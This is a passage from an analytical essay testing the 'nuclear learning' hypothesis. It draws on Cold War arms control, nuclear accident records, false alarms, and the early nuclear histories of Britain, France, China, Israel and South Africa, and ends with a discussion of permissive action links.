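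China's first test in October 1964 increased alarm about the spread of nuclear weapons. In late 1966 Moscow stopped pressing for an explicit ban on NATO's arrangements for allied forces to deliver American nuclear weapons in wartime. Washington let a plan for a jointly crewed NATO missile fleet lapse. These compromises made the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 possible. Soviet policy had changed greatly, since Khrushchev had once promised China a prototype bomb.

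In Narang and Sagan's book, Bell and Miller leave this area out of their assessment of Nye. They argue that judging other countries' weapons programmes is different from managing one's own arsenal, and easier to learn. The distinction is reasonable, but it excludes one of Nye's stronger cases.

An arms race is stable if neither side's weapons push the other to keep building. The SALT I agreements of 1972 seemed intended to achieve this. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited each country to two missile defense sites, which left both open to retaliation. A five-year interim agreement froze the number of missile launchers, leaving the Soviet Union with 1,618 land-based launchers and the United States with a little over 1,050.

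The agreement did not limit warheads. The Nixon administration expected to have about 3,200 independently targetable warheads when the interim agreement expired in 1977, and kept developing a new land-based missile, submarine missile and bomber. Thomas Schelling, a founder of arms control theory, complained in 1985 that negotiators had argued over numbers of weapons while accuracy and speed of delivery improved, making a disarming first strike more feasible. Bell and Miller point out that Nye himself found little learning in this area.

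*Negotiating Primacy* (2025) disputes that the two sides even agreed on a goal. The START I treaty of 1991 named strategic stability as a shared interest, but the article argues that each government used its own version of the idea to advance a competing agenda. They may therefore have signed the same text after drawing different lessons.

Nye also found little learning about the structure of deterrent forces. Neither side settled on forces suited only to retaliation. He does record a small case of vicarious learning, in which the US Air Force decided that keeping rail-mobile missiles in garrison might be safe enough after it saw the Soviet Union do so with its SS-24.

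Soviet policy shifted somewhat in the mid-1970s. According to Snyder (1988), spending on strategic weapons levelled off and the doctrine for fighting a nuclear war began to change. He connects these changes to disappointment with Brezhnev's expensive and unsuccessful policies. If he is right, Soviet leaders learned more from a failed foreign policy than from nuclear danger.

### Did the German settlement end the crises?

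The historian Marc Trachtenberg explains the calm after 1963 without nuclear learning. In *A Constructed Peace* (1999), he argues that the Berlin crises arose because Germany's future was unsettled. No treaty had confirmed the country's division, and Moscow feared that a nuclear-armed West Germany would one day try to overturn it. On this reading, Khrushchev put pressure on West Berlin partly to warn the Western powers against letting the West Germans have the bomb. Dean Rusk, Kennedy's secretary of state, thought that Moscow might go to war over an independent West German nuclear force.

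The test ban helped settle the question. It would make a West German bomb harder to build, and according to Cameron, American and Soviet officials attached an unwritten bargain to it. If the Soviets left West Berlin alone, West Germany would have less reason to want nuclear weapons, and it would be wise to forgo them to keep Berlin safe. The United States also agreed to keep a sizeable force in Germany more or less permanently. Trachtenberg calls the result a "web of understandings".

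Bell and Miller use this explanation to argue against Nye, and add that tension returned in the 1980s when the political agreement began to break down. Khrushchev was satisfied with Berlin months before the Cuban crisis, which gives their argument some support.

However, the settlement may have depended on learning. Kennedy was already considering such a trade in mid-1961 but could not bring himself to confront the West Germans. In Cameron's account, Kennedy could deal with the issue only after the Soviet position changed, and it changed because failure in Cuba had convinced Khrushchev that confrontation could achieve nothing more. The crisis may have made Khrushchev willing to accept a settlement, which then kept the peace after he left office.

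The German case can't show which of the two explanations is right, because the dispute over Germany was settled at about the same time as the Cuban crisis frightened leaders. A dispute that remained unsettled after 1962 would be a better test. The Middle East had one, and war there led to an American nuclear alert in October 1973. This favours Trachtenberg's explanation, although the alert was far less dangerous than the Cuban crisis and the war ended without fighting between the superpowers.

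### Alerts, first-use plans and the search for superiority

Nuclear signalling continued after 1962. President Richard Nixon considered using nuclear weapons in Vietnam several times. In October 1969 he secretly put American nuclear forces on alert as part of an effort to make Moscow press North Vietnam into a settlement. The effort achieved little. He used another alert as a signal during the 1973 Arab-Israeli war. The Carter administration later reportedly considered using tactical nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded Iran.

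These actions were milder than Khrushchev's, as a defender of Nye could point out. Nixon set no public deadline and did not secretly move missiles next to his rival's territory. But he still used nuclear pressure to influence Hanoi, which leaders would not have done if they had learned that the weapons were useful only for deterring an attack.

Both countries also kept forces and plans designed for using nuclear weapons first. Each began with plans for massive use and gradually added more limited options, which Bell and Miller regard as a move towards more usable weapons. Neither side fully gave up on superiority. The United States in particular continued to develop missile defences, as well as weapons that could destroy Soviet missiles before launch.

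Cameron argues that American leaders could understand the danger and still have a reason for their policy. Washington had promised to defend its allies with nuclear weapons if necessary, and feared that they would build their own if they stopped believing the promise. By the time of the test ban, Kennedy understood that even an American first strike could not meaningfully limit the damage from Soviet retaliation. Yet in November 1962 he told the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, that the United States had got its way on Cuba because of superior conventional and nuclear forces, and that the West should strengthen both.

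Nixon had similar concerns, telling his National Security Council that "to our allies and the public, appearances matter". Kennedy and Nixon could doubt the military value of an advantage and still pay for it, so a government's weapons are an unreliable guide to what its leaders have learned. The new weapons could also alarm Moscow, whatever their purpose.

### Weapon accidents

The numbers for accidents are better. Bell and Miller report nineteen accidents with American nuclear weapons in the 1950s, twelve in the 1960s and one between 1970 and 1980. Their figures come from *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Accidents* (1981) by the Center for Defense Information, a research group led by retired officers, which reprinted the Pentagon's list and added comments. The entries in the Department of Defense's *Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving U.S. Nuclear Weapons 1950-1980* add up to the same totals.

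| Period | Accidents on the official list | Involving aircraft | Identified as airborne alert flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–1959 | 19 | 19 | 0 |
| 1960–1969 | 12 | 8 | 3 |
| 1970–1980 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Under airborne alert, the US Air Force kept some nuclear-armed bombers in the air at all times so that a surprise attack could not destroy them on the ground. In January 1966 one of these bombers collided with a tanker aircraft over Palomares in Spain. When two of its four bombs hit the ground, their conventional explosives went off and scattered radioactive material. In January 1968 another bomber crashed near Thule in Greenland, and fire destroyed all four of its bombs. Within days Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, ordered nuclear weapons off the planes on airborne alert.

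The Department gives three reasons for ending the flights in 1968: the accidents, the cost, and the arrival of long-range missiles that could survive an attack and respond quickly. The first reason meets a strict standard for learning, since officials changed their orders and traced the change to particular events. But the Air Force had continued the flights for two years after Palomares, until a similar accident.

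Ending airborne alert explains only part of the fall in accidents. Three of the twelve accidents in the 1960s, and perhaps a fourth, happened during airborne alert flights. In the possible fourth, a B-52 carrying two weapons ran out of fuel over California in 1961 before it could meet its tanker. The others happened on the ground, in transit or at sea. In one, a warhead fell 75 feet down a missile silo during repairs. In another, an attack plane carrying a nuclear weapon rolled off an aircraft carrier's elevator into the Pacific.

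The broader shift from bombers to missiles probably mattered more. Aircraft were involved in 27 of the 32 accidents, and a missile in a silo can't crash on take-off or collide with a tanker. This shift made weapons safer, but the two governments would have built long-range missiles even if there had been no accidents. On the other hand, the United States had far more weapons in the 1970s than in the early 1950s, so accidents per weapon fell even more steeply than the table shows.

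The accidents also became more serious before they became rare. Crews often carried early bombs with the capsule of nuclear material removed, so a crash could set off only the conventional explosives. Later designs relied instead on built-in safety devices, which prevented any nuclear explosion, even a partial one. However, the accidents at Palomares and Thule still spread nuclear material widely, the only ones on the list to do so.

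The count also depends on what officials chose to include. In 1968 the Pentagon listed 17 accidents. Its later list had 32, but Maggelet and Oskins (2014) note in *How Many Broken Arrows?* that even this one omits four failed launches of Thor missiles at Johnston Island in the Pacific in 1962. Adding these would raise the total for the 1960s to 16, close to the total for the 1950s. The large improvement would then have come after 1968.

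The list of accidents omits less serious events. In 1966 a warhead separated from a missile aboard an American warship, fell about eight feet and was dented. The Department classed this as a "significant incident" rather than an accident. According to the William J. Perry Project's *Nuclear Accidents*, a 1970s study found that at least 1,200 American nuclear weapons had been involved in incidents between 1950 and 1968.

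The official list has no accidents between spring 1968 and September 1980, but the Center for Defense Information cites Air Force figures of 125 accidents at Titan missile sites in three states between 1975 and 1979. In 1978 a leak at a site in Kansas killed two airmen. The single accident in the last row of the table happened in Arkansas in 1980, when a repairman dropped a wrench socket that punctured a Titan's fuel tank. The missile exploded hours later and threw its nine-megaton warhead 600 feet. Unredacted's *Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving Nuclear Weapons* (2013) reports that the Pentagon prepared its list of 32 accidents only after this explosion.

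Much less is known about Soviet accidents. Bell and Miller count three Soviet submarines that exploded or caught fire in the 1980s, at least two of them with nuclear weapons aboard. The Soviet navy had still not solved this problem by its fourth decade with the bomb.

### False alarms and Able Archer

In November 1979 the American air defence command, NORAD, wrongly concluded that a large Soviet attack was on its way because someone had put a training tape into a live warning computer. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, was a few minutes from waking President Jimmy Carter to discuss retaliation when officers found the mistake. In 1980 faulty computer chips produced more false warnings.

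The Soviet Union had its own false alarm in September 1983, when satellites appeared to detect incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that the warning was false and did not alert Soviet leaders, although his instructions required him to. The episode is hard to use as evidence of organizational learning because he kept the system safe by departing from its procedures.

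All these alarms happened more than thirty years after each country's first nuclear test, which is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the nuclear learning hypothesis. One reply is that the warning systems were much newer than the arsenals, so neither country had thirty years of experience with early-warning satellites. This makes the hypothesis more plausible but less comforting, since it would mean that an old nuclear state becomes inexperienced again whenever it installs a new system.

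Two months after Petrov's alarm, NATO held an exercise called Able Archer 83 to rehearse its procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Bell and Miller follow historians who think the exercise led Soviet officials to seriously consider whether the United States was preparing a first strike. A secret 1990 review by President George H. W. Bush's intelligence advisory board also concluded that the danger had been real. In a 2020 article based on Warsaw Pact archives, the historian Simon Miles argued instead that Soviet leaders did not expect an attack and that later writers had exaggerated the scare.

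The dispute matters more for judging how close the two sides came to war than for what Reagan learned. He wrote in his memoirs that he was surprised to find that many Soviet leaders genuinely feared the United States. Believing in their fear could have made him more careful, even if Miles is right that the exercise caused little of it. Cameron argues that large antinuclear protests in the United States and Western Europe also influenced Reagan's shift towards negotiation.

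### Sagan on why organizations learned so little

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan used the American record of accidents and false alarms to compare two theories about hazardous technology. One holds that organizations can run it safely if their leaders put safety first, install backups and learn from errors. The other, the sociologist Charles Perrow's normal accidents theory, holds that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and leave little time to intervene. Sagan expected American nuclear forces to fit the more optimistic theory, since they had money, discipline and every reason to be careful, but he found that Perrow's fitted better.

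False warnings of attack continued after the Cuban crisis. On 28 October 1962, the day Khrushchev announced his retreat from Cuba, operators at a radar station in New Jersey reported a missile heading for Florida. A test tape simulating an attack from Cuba had been running when a real satellite came into view. In 1979, a simulated attack again got into the live warning system. Even if NORAD had learned to keep test tapes away from its live computers, it would still have had the chip failures that caused false warnings in 1980.

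Sagan found some learning, but several pressures limited it. Commanders had reasons to describe a close call as proof that the safeguards worked. Operators who expected blame had reasons not to report their errors, and secrecy kept the reports they did write from people who could have used them. Backups could also create new dangers, as when an extra sensor or computer produced a false warning.

The best reply to Sagan is that the safeguards worked. Officers caught each American false alarm by checking it against other information, and none of the 32 accidents caused a nuclear explosion. In 1981 the Center for Defense Information predicted that accidents would become more likely as the number of weapons grew during the decade. Nukestrat's *Nuclear Weapons Accidents* still lists the Arkansas explosion of 1980 as the most recent known American accident of this kind. Later accidents may have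 been kept secret, but the public record doesn't show the increase the Center expected.

A weaker form of Sagan's argument still holds after this reply. The record suggests that American organizations became better at preventing the types of accident they had already had. There is much less evidence about whether they could prevent failures they had not yet imagined, and a single such failure with nuclear weapons could be catastrophic.

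### Pelopidas on luck

In *The Unbearable Lightness of Luck* (2017), Benoît Pelopidas extends the criticism from organizations to leaders and scholars. He argues that the Cuban crisis encouraged false confidence that leaders can control nuclear crises. People who know that the crisis ended peacefully look for the decisions that ended it and credit Kennedy and Khrushchev with good management. They pay less attention to dangers that neither man knew about or could have stopped.

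During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials planning an invasion did not know that Soviet troops in Cuba had tactical nuclear weapons. American ships also harassed Soviet submarines near Cuba without knowing that the submarines carried nuclear torpedoes. If such episodes ended well by chance, a leader who studies the crisis for lessons in firmness and careful signalling may be willing to enter another one.

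Pelopidas's argument also challenges Cohen's theory, which depends on frightened leaders believing they have some control. Pelopidas sees that belief as part of the danger. The two scholars may be describing different people, since Khrushchev avoided another such crisis while many who studied his retreat concluded that pressure had worked. Kennedy's remark to Adenauer about superior forces shows how quickly people could reach that conclusion.

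Steven Miller, in *Nuclear Weapons in a Changing Global Order*, gives a more favourable account, in which the crises and near misses of the early Cold War spurred governments to build up arms control. The hotline and the accident agreement support him, since governments fully confident of their control would have had little reason to sign either. Washington and Moscow had learned that communication could fail and that machines and people make mistakes. Pelopidas's criticism applies better to what they did with that knowledge, because they went on using nuclear alerts as signals.

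Luck is also difficult to measure. A crisis can end peacefully through chance, skill or safeguards that would have worked again, and we can't tell from one crisis how often each would have succeeded. Soon after the Cuban crisis, McNamara, who had helped to manage it, was reported to have said that crisis management had replaced strategy. By 2003 he was saying, like Pelopidas, that luck had prevented nuclear war, but he had been out of office for 35 years.

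## Britain, France, China, Israel and South Africa as new nuclear states, 1952 to 1991

Five more states acquired nuclear weapons between 1952 and 1979, in very different circumstances. Britain and France were declining powers under American protection. China was a huge, poor country that had quarrelled with both superpowers. Israel and South Africa were at odds with most of their neighbours. All five should have gone through a dangerous phase if every new nuclear state does. If only some did, their situations may matter more than their inexperience, as Bell argues in *Nuclear Reactions*.

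### Bell's theory of nuclear opportunism

Bell starts from the idea that nuclear weapons make many policies easier to carry out. Opponents have to be more cautious about escalating, outside powers have more reason to stay out, and a few bombers can replace some of the troops a state keeps abroad. He argues that governments use this freedom to pursue goals they already had. They may push harder in existing disputes (aggression), take on new goals or allies (expansion), defy an ally (independence), strengthen an ally (bolstering), stand firm when challenged (steadfastness) or accept less in a dispute (compromise).

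Three questions predict which of these a state will choose:

1. Does it face a serious threat to its territory, or is it fighting a war? If so, it will use the weapons for aggression and steadfastness against that enemy, and the other questions do not matter.
2. If not, does a stronger ally protect it? If so, it will act more independently of that ally.
3. Is its power rising or falling? A secure, rising state will expand its role, bolster its allies and stand firm. A secure but declining one will only try to keep what it has, by bolstering allies and standing firm.

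None of the questions is about how long the state has had the bomb. The theory implies that some new nuclear states will become more aggressive, that others won't, and that the behaviour will last until circumstances change. Bell looks mainly for changes when a state acquires the bomb, so his evidence can show whether new nuclear states are dangerous but not whether they become less so over time.

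He dates acquisition from when a state can carry out its own nuclear plans. This makes sense, since a bomb that no aircraft can deliver may change little, but it moves Britain's starting date by three years.

### Britain and France

Britain tested its first bomb in October 1952. It planned to use its nuclear weapons against Soviet cities and air bases, but the first British bomber that could reach them, the Valiant, did not enter service until 1955. Bell therefore expects British policy to change in 1955, with Britain acting more independently of Washington, giving junior allies more support and standing firmer against challengers.

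His best evidence is about Britain's commitments to its allies. Britain's armed forces shrank from more than 800,000 people in 1954 to 520,000 in 1960, yet it kept its commitments in Asia, the Middle East and Europe. It promised nuclear-armed bombers in place of troops it could no longer afford. The link to nuclear weapons is clear because British officials explained this exchange in internal papers and in Parliament.

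The link is weaker in the crises Bell compares. In 1951 Iran nationalized its British-run oil industry. Britain had forces ready to seize the refinery at Abadan but held back because the United States objected. After Saudi forces occupied the Buraimi oasis in Arabia in 1952, Britain agreed to arbitration under American pressure. In October 1955, however, it abandoned the arbitration and drove the Saudis out without telling Washington first. A year later it invaded Egypt despite President Eisenhower's warnings.

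Bell concedes that this evidence is only a correlation. Anthony Eden became prime minister in 1955, the year the Valiants arrived. That October he told his cabinet that Britain should stop waiting for American approval in the Middle East, citing Britain's dependence on the region's oil and its longer experience there. The new prime minister may explain the change just as well as the new bombers do. Britain also had France and Israel as partners against Egypt, but had no partners at Abadan.

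The Suez invasion was reckless, and it drew a Soviet nuclear threat. But Britain averaged 2.6 militarized disputes a year in the decade before 1955 and 2.3 in the decade after, so it did not become more warlike overall. American financial pressure, more than fear of nuclear war, forced it to withdraw from Egypt. Britain continued to intervene abroad after this humiliation, sending forces to Oman in 1957 and Jordan in 1958.

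France tested a bomb in February 1960 and put nuclear-armed Mirage IV bombers on alert in 1964. Its situation resembled Britain's, and Bell expects a state in that position to seek independence. President Charles de Gaulle did withdraw France from NATO's military command soon afterwards. He had long said that a country without nuclear weapons did not control its own destiny.

The French force was too weak to give France much real independence, according to *Unfit for purpose*, a study of French nuclear weapons from 1956 to 1974. A French air force note of 1959 estimated that France would need at least 316 bombers to get through Soviet defences alone, but its front-line squadrons had 36. Even after refuelling in the air, these bombers could not reach Moscow. The study concludes that France had no credible deterrent until 1974, when its third missile submarine was in service. De Gaulle may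 still have felt freer with a bomb, but he could not have relied on being able to destroy the largest Soviet cities.

France had no nuclear crisis of its own in its first ten years, but those years held two dangers that a count of crises would not include. French leaders hoped that firing their own weapons would draw the United States into using its much larger force, a plan scholars call a catalytic posture. In 1963 de Gaulle compared France to "a man with a lighter walking through a gunpowder magazine". The second danger was a loss of oversight. A Mirage IV once took off from its base at Orange carrying a nuclear bomb, and de Gaulle's chief of staff did not tell him.

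*Unfit for purpose* also contains a good example of vicarious learning. In July 1959, six months before the first French test, the scientist Francis Perrin, one of the two heads of France's atomic energy commission, warned de Gaulle that a few bombs could create "a dangerous illusion of force and independence". He said the bombs would be useless in smaller wars, citing Britain's experience at Suez. De Gaulle went ahead with the programme.

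### South Africa and Israel

South Africa's white minority government also had a catalytic plan. If a war went badly, it would threaten to test a nuclear device, hoping that Western governments would step in to prevent the test. This required only a crude device and enough enriched uranium, which South Africa had by late 1979. Bell's theory predicts aggression in South Africa's circumstances at the time, when it was fighting in Angola against insurgents who wanted independence for neighbouring Namibia and feared that the Soviet Union and Cuba would send more forces.

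South Africa's conduct fits the prediction. Bell lists three major operations in Angola in 1977–79 and fourteen in 1980–82. The earlier ones were brief and mostly close to the border, although paratroopers raided a camp about 250 kilometres inside Angola in 1978. In 1980 South African troops stayed for about three weeks to hunt insurgents, and in 1981 they struck 300 kilometres from the border. South Africa's militarized disputes rose from 1.25 a year in the decade before it acquired nuclear weapons to 1.55 a year in the decade after.

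Retired South African officials told Bell that fear of Soviet escalation had restrained them in the 1970s, and that nuclear weapons could help control escalation. Fidel Castro wrote that Cuban troops in Angola advanced at night, in groups of no more than 1,000, because South Africa might use nuclear weapons.

South Africa is the clearest case among the five of a state that became more aggressive after it acquired the bomb, but there are other explanations for the change. It had already sent troops almost to Luanda, the Angolan capital, in 1975, when it expected American support. Prime Minister John Vorster, who had restrained the army, left office in 1978, and his successor, P. W. Botha, approved a more active strategy. The army was also acquiring better conventional weapons. Officials were generally unwilling to say outright that the bomb had made aggression easier, and many relevant documents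 are secret or no longer exist.

South Africa dismantled its weapons around 1990, as it sought to end its international isolation. This was a much larger change than the caution Cohen's theory predicts, but it had political causes and did not follow a nuclear scare.

Israel assembled its first weapons just before the war of June 1967. Because Israel faced serious threats to its territory, Bell expects both aggression and steadfastness, but finds clear evidence only of steadfastness. Israel struck Egypt first in 1967, but it might well have done so without nuclear weapons, and it won with conventional forces.

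Israel's most serious crisis as a new nuclear state came in October 1973, when Egypt and Syria launched a surprise attack to recover the land they had lost in 1967. Israeli leaders feared defeat. Prime Minister Golda Meir rejected an open nuclear threat. Defence Minister Moshe Dayan raised the nuclear alert level and ordered missile checks that American intelligence could observe. Bell thinks these checks helped persuade the United States to resupply Israel with conventional arms.

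The 1973 crisis did not visibly change Israel's nuclear policy. Israel continued to hide its arsenal and rely on conventional superiority, as it had before the war. If its leaders learned anything, it may have been that a discreet alert could bring American help, which would be a reason to repeat it.

### China before and after its first test

American intelligence agencies could not agree on how China would behave with nuclear weapons. Bell quotes a 1963 estimate that predicted in one paragraph that the bomb would probably not change Chinese policy much, and in the next that it would probably make China more assertive. An official added a footnote calling the two statements "somewhat inconsistent".

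President Kennedy was worried enough about China's nuclear program to consider attacking it. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* reports that the options included using tactical nuclear weapons against Chinese nuclear facilities and sending in saboteurs from Taiwan. The Americans decided against an attack, partly because they thought the military consequences would be too severe, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

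China's relations with the United States then improved, and within ten years of its first test they were more stable than they had been for decades, according to Sagerstrom's undergraduate thesis, *Proliferation & Instability* (2019). He proposes that established nuclear states are most hostile to a newcomer before its first test and become less hostile afterwards. His statistical analysis gives this little support, and China's relations with the Soviet Union contradict it, because the two countries' worst crisis came five years after China's test.

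The crisis began on Zhenbao, a disputed island in the Ussuri River on the Chinese-Soviet border. By February 1969 Soviet patrols there had become more aggressive, and fighting had seriously wounded several Chinese soldiers. In March Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet force. Fuhrmann reports that the Soviet Union then seriously considered attacking China's nuclear facilities. This is evidence against Waltz's view that preventive strikes against states that might have nuclear weapons were "hard to imagine".

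Cohen describes how China prepared for an attack. The government moved large numbers of people out of the cities and had the rest dig tunnels. In August Mao said it was unwise to keep all the central officials in Beijing because a single atomic bomb could kill many of them, and the top leaders soon left the capital. The government feared that an aircraft bringing Soviet negotiators to Beijing in October might be part of a surprise attack, so it placed specially trained battalions around the airport.

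On 18 October, when its leaders expected the aircraft, China put its missile forces on their highest alert, ready for immediate launch. The next day the defence minister, Lin Biao, demanded news of the flight every few minutes. The talks went ahead safely, but Chinese forces stayed on full alert for another six months. China and the Soviet Union later agreed on measures to prevent border conflicts, and Cohen says China has not used force against Soviet or Russian positions since.

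China had few missiles and could have lost them to a first strike, so a false report about one aircraft might have led it to launch them.

Some details in Cohen's account are wrong. He puts Soviet deaths in the March ambush at 200, but the usual figure for all the fighting that month is about 60. He also places the Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, on the October flight. A deputy foreign minister led that delegation, and Kosygin had met his Chinese counterpart at Beijing airport in September. These errors do not disprove the alert, but they are a reason to treat the finer details with care.

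### Did fear make Mao cautious?

Cohen thinks that Mao, like Khrushchev, became cautious because he had feared imminent nuclear war. There is good evidence that Mao was afraid, since his government emptied offices and moved its leaders out of the capital. The evidence for Khrushchev's fear is weaker, because he described it mostly in speeches and conversations when he had a retreat to defend.

It is harder to show that the bomb had made Mao reckless in the first place. China had fought the United States in Korea, shelled islands held by Taiwan and fought India in 1962, all before its first nuclear test. The ambush at Zhenbao was a small operation by comparison. Cohen does not quote Mao or any other Chinese leader as saying that nuclear weapons made the ambush safe. He also gives no example of a Chinese nuclear threat before it, whereas Khrushchev openly made nuclear threats for years.

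Cohen expects fear to restrain mainly leaders who think they can influence whether war breaks out, and it is also unclear whether Mao thought he could. In October 1969, Chinese generals spoke of "the coming Soviet surprise attack", as if Moscow had already decided. Mao agreed to talks, so he probably thought he had some influence, but the fear of an attack under cover of those talks suggests that he was far from sure.

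On a rival view, China was restrained about nuclear weapons from the start. Bell draws on Taylor Fravel and Evan Medeiros, who describe China's arsenal as "small, unsophisticated, and, arguably, highly vulnerable". They argue that Mao and the later leader Deng Xiaoping saw nuclear weapons mainly as a way to deter nuclear attack and resist nuclear threats. American threats during the Korean War and the 1954 crisis over two islands held by Taiwan had made China want the bomb, which Mao said it could not do without "if we don't want to be bullied".

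The two views partly concern different things. Fravel and Medeiros explain why China built few weapons and gave them a narrow purpose, while Cohen explains why China stopped attacking Soviet troops. Chinese leaders could have held modest ideas about nuclear weapons from 1964 and still learned in 1969 that a border ambush might provoke a nuclear attack.

Accounts differ on the role of the 1969 crisis in China's nuclear policy, but the evidence favours the view that China was restrained from early on. It already held views similar to its modest doctrine before 1969, so the crisis was not the reason it adopted that doctrine. China did not respond to the scare by trying to match the superpowers' arsenals, although it later modernized its forces to make sure that it could still retaliate.

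Border policy is the better evidence for Cohen, but the calm could have had causes other than fear. China was improving its relations with the United States in the same years, which gave Mao a safer way to balance Soviet power. But in 1979, under Deng, China invaded Vietnam, which had recently signed a treaty with the Soviet Union. If the fear of 1969 had taught Chinese leaders to avoid risking war with Moscow, that lesson had weakened within ten years or applied only to direct attacks on Soviet forces.

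China is a problem for Bell's theory too, and he admits that the theory gets it "largely wrong". He judges that in 1964 China was rising in power and faced no severe threat to its territory, so the theory predicts that it would use the bomb to expand its influence and bolster its allies. China did neither in any obvious way. Bell suggests that this is because Mao believed in manpower over technology, a factor the theory leaves out.

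Treating the Soviet Union as a serious threat to Chinese territory might change the answer. The theory would then predict aggression and firmness against Moscow, which fits the ambush at Zhenbao fairly well. But if the prediction depends so heavily on how a scholar classifies one threat, the theory is less useful to a government that has to judge the threat in advance.

### The new nuclear state as a target

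The plans to attack China belong to a larger pattern. Fuhrmann, writing before the recent strikes on Iran, counted more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear facilities or materials in states without nuclear weapons. The main ones, with the attacks on Iran added, are:

| Date | Attacker | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1942–44 | Britain and its allies | Heavy water plant in German-occupied Norway | The first raid failed; later ones delayed production |
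| 1980 | Iran | Iraq's Osiraq reactor | Minor damage |
| 1981 | Israel | Osiraq | Destroyed the reactor |
| 1984 onwards | Iraq | Iran's unfinished power plant at Bushehr | Varying damage in repeated raids |
| 1991 | United States | Many Iraqi sites | Heavy damage at some; others escaped |
| 1993 | United States | Iraqi enrichment plant | Set back one method of enrichment |
| 1998 | United States and Britain | Iraqi weapons sites | Apparently hit only one plant relevant to the nuclear programme |
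| 2007 | Israel | Syrian reactor at al Kibar | Heavy damage |
| June 2025 | Israel and the United States | Iranian nuclear sites | Destroyed or badly damaged most enrichment plants |
| From February 2026 | United States and Israel | Iranian nuclear sites | Further damage |

Governments considered many other attacks. Egypt planned to destroy Dimona, Israel's main nuclear site, during the 1967 crisis, when Israel was assembling its first weapons. In the 1970s the Soviet Union detected apparent preparations for a South African nuclear test and asked the United States to help it attack an important South African plant, but Washington did not agree. Three of the five states in this section were possible targets around the time they acquired the bomb.

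Fuhrmann finds that attacks on nuclear programmes are more likely when the two states have a history of violent conflict and when the target is highly authoritarian. Attackers also consider whether a raid would work and what the consequences would be. This helps explain why nobody expected the United States to bomb Britain's programme. A new nuclear state may therefore be in danger because of its enemies and its form of government, however carefully it behaves.

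The risk seems to be greatest before a state has a usable weapon. Sagerstrom summarizes a 2012 statistical study by Sobek, Foster and Robison, who found that the chance of being attacked rises as a state gets closer to the bomb and falls once it has one, though not immediately below the level for states with no nuclear programme. The Soviet plans of 1969 and Iraq's attempt to hit Dimona with missiles in 1991, when Israel had been a nuclear state for over twenty years, show that some danger can remain.

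Some of a new nuclear state's disputes may therefore result from its rivals' threats, and it may have fewer disputes once its weapons are too well hidden or too numerous for them to destroy.

Iran is the latest example. A twelve-day Israeli and American campaign in June 2025 wrecked most of Iran's enrichment plants, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The exception was a plant at Isfahan, which Iran had declared but has not let International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors visit. A new war that began on 28 February 2026 brought more attacks on nuclear sites, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. In July, Iran accused the United States of striking an unfinished nuclear power plant at Darkhovin (Naharnet, *Iran calls on IAEA to condemn strikes on under-construction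 nuclear site*, 2026).

The attacks did great damage but left much uncertain. In August experts warned that Iran might still have enough highly enriched uranium for up to ten bombs after further processing (Ynetnews, *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat*, 2026). In November Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss monitoring while under military threat (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). As of 19 November inspectors had still not returned to the sites bombed in 2025 (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

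The strikes may also have changed how Iran would behave if it did build a bomb. In 2021 Bell thought Iran faced no serious threat to its territory, so he expected a nuclear-armed Iran to support its allies and stand firm, without becoming more aggressive towards its neighbours. But his theory predicts that a state at war would use the bomb to act more aggressively towards its enemy as well as to stand firm against it. Cohen had warned in 2015 that attacking Iran would encourage it to build nuclear weapons. The loss of inspections makes it harder to know whether he was right.

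### How the five cases fit the hypothesis

The table sets each of the five states' records against the three claims of the nuclear learning hypothesis. In the last column, American safety help to Britain and France counts as learning from others.

| State and starting date | Was it more dangerous as a newcomer? | Did a scare make it cautious? | Did it have to learn for itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
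| Britain: test 1952, long-range bombers 1955 | Unclear. It defied Washington more often but had slightly fewer disputes. | No. It kept intervening abroad after Suez. | Not entirely. It received American safety help. |
| France: test 1960, bombers 1964 | Partly. It had no nuclear crisis of its own, but its plans and control of weapons carried risks. | No clear scare. | Not entirely. Perrin drew a warning from Suez, and France received American safety help. |
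| China: test 1964 | Unclear. It attacked Soviet troops in 1969 but had fought larger wars without the bomb. | Probably on the Soviet border, though better relations with Washington may also have helped. | Partly. Its nuclear restraint came before its own crisis. |
| Israel: first weapons 1967 | No clear change. | No visible change after 1973. | Little evidence either way. |
| South Africa: usable device 1979 | Probably. It raided Angola more often and stayed longer, but its leaders and conventional weapons had also changed. | No. It disarmed for political reasons. | Little evidence either way. |

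## How weapon safety and control passed to later nuclear states, 1958 to 2026

Because the United States helped Britain and France with weapon safety, they did not have to learn everything from their own accidents. Such help works only if the knowledge arrives early enough and the new nuclear state wants it.

### The always/never dilemma and the first locks

A government wants its nuclear weapons always to work when it orders their use and never to detonate otherwise. Writers call this conflict the always/never dilemma. If a commander can fire without waiting for a code, the state can retaliate even after an enemy has killed its president, but the commander can also fire without permission. Storing warheads apart from their missiles prevents that, but crews then need time to put them together, and an enemy may attack before they finish.

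Coded locks, or permissive action links (PALs), ease the dilemma. Troops can keep a complete weapon near the front while a higher authority holds the unlocking code. Narang (2020) explains that a modern PAL allows only a limited number of tries, and that it delays unauthorized use but does not rule it out. The United States also used a two-man rule, which, according to the Carnegie Endowment, required two officers to act at the same moment to launch a missile.

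The United States developed PALs because it worried about the nuclear weapons it had placed with NATO allies in Europe. According to the National Security Archive, Kennedy wondered whether American control of these weapons "actually conformed to law", and he stopped sending more until plans for PALs were under way. Officials feared that an ally might seize a weapon or that a psychotic soldier might try to fire one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the weapons were already safe enough and argued that "no single device can be expected to increase both safety and readiness".

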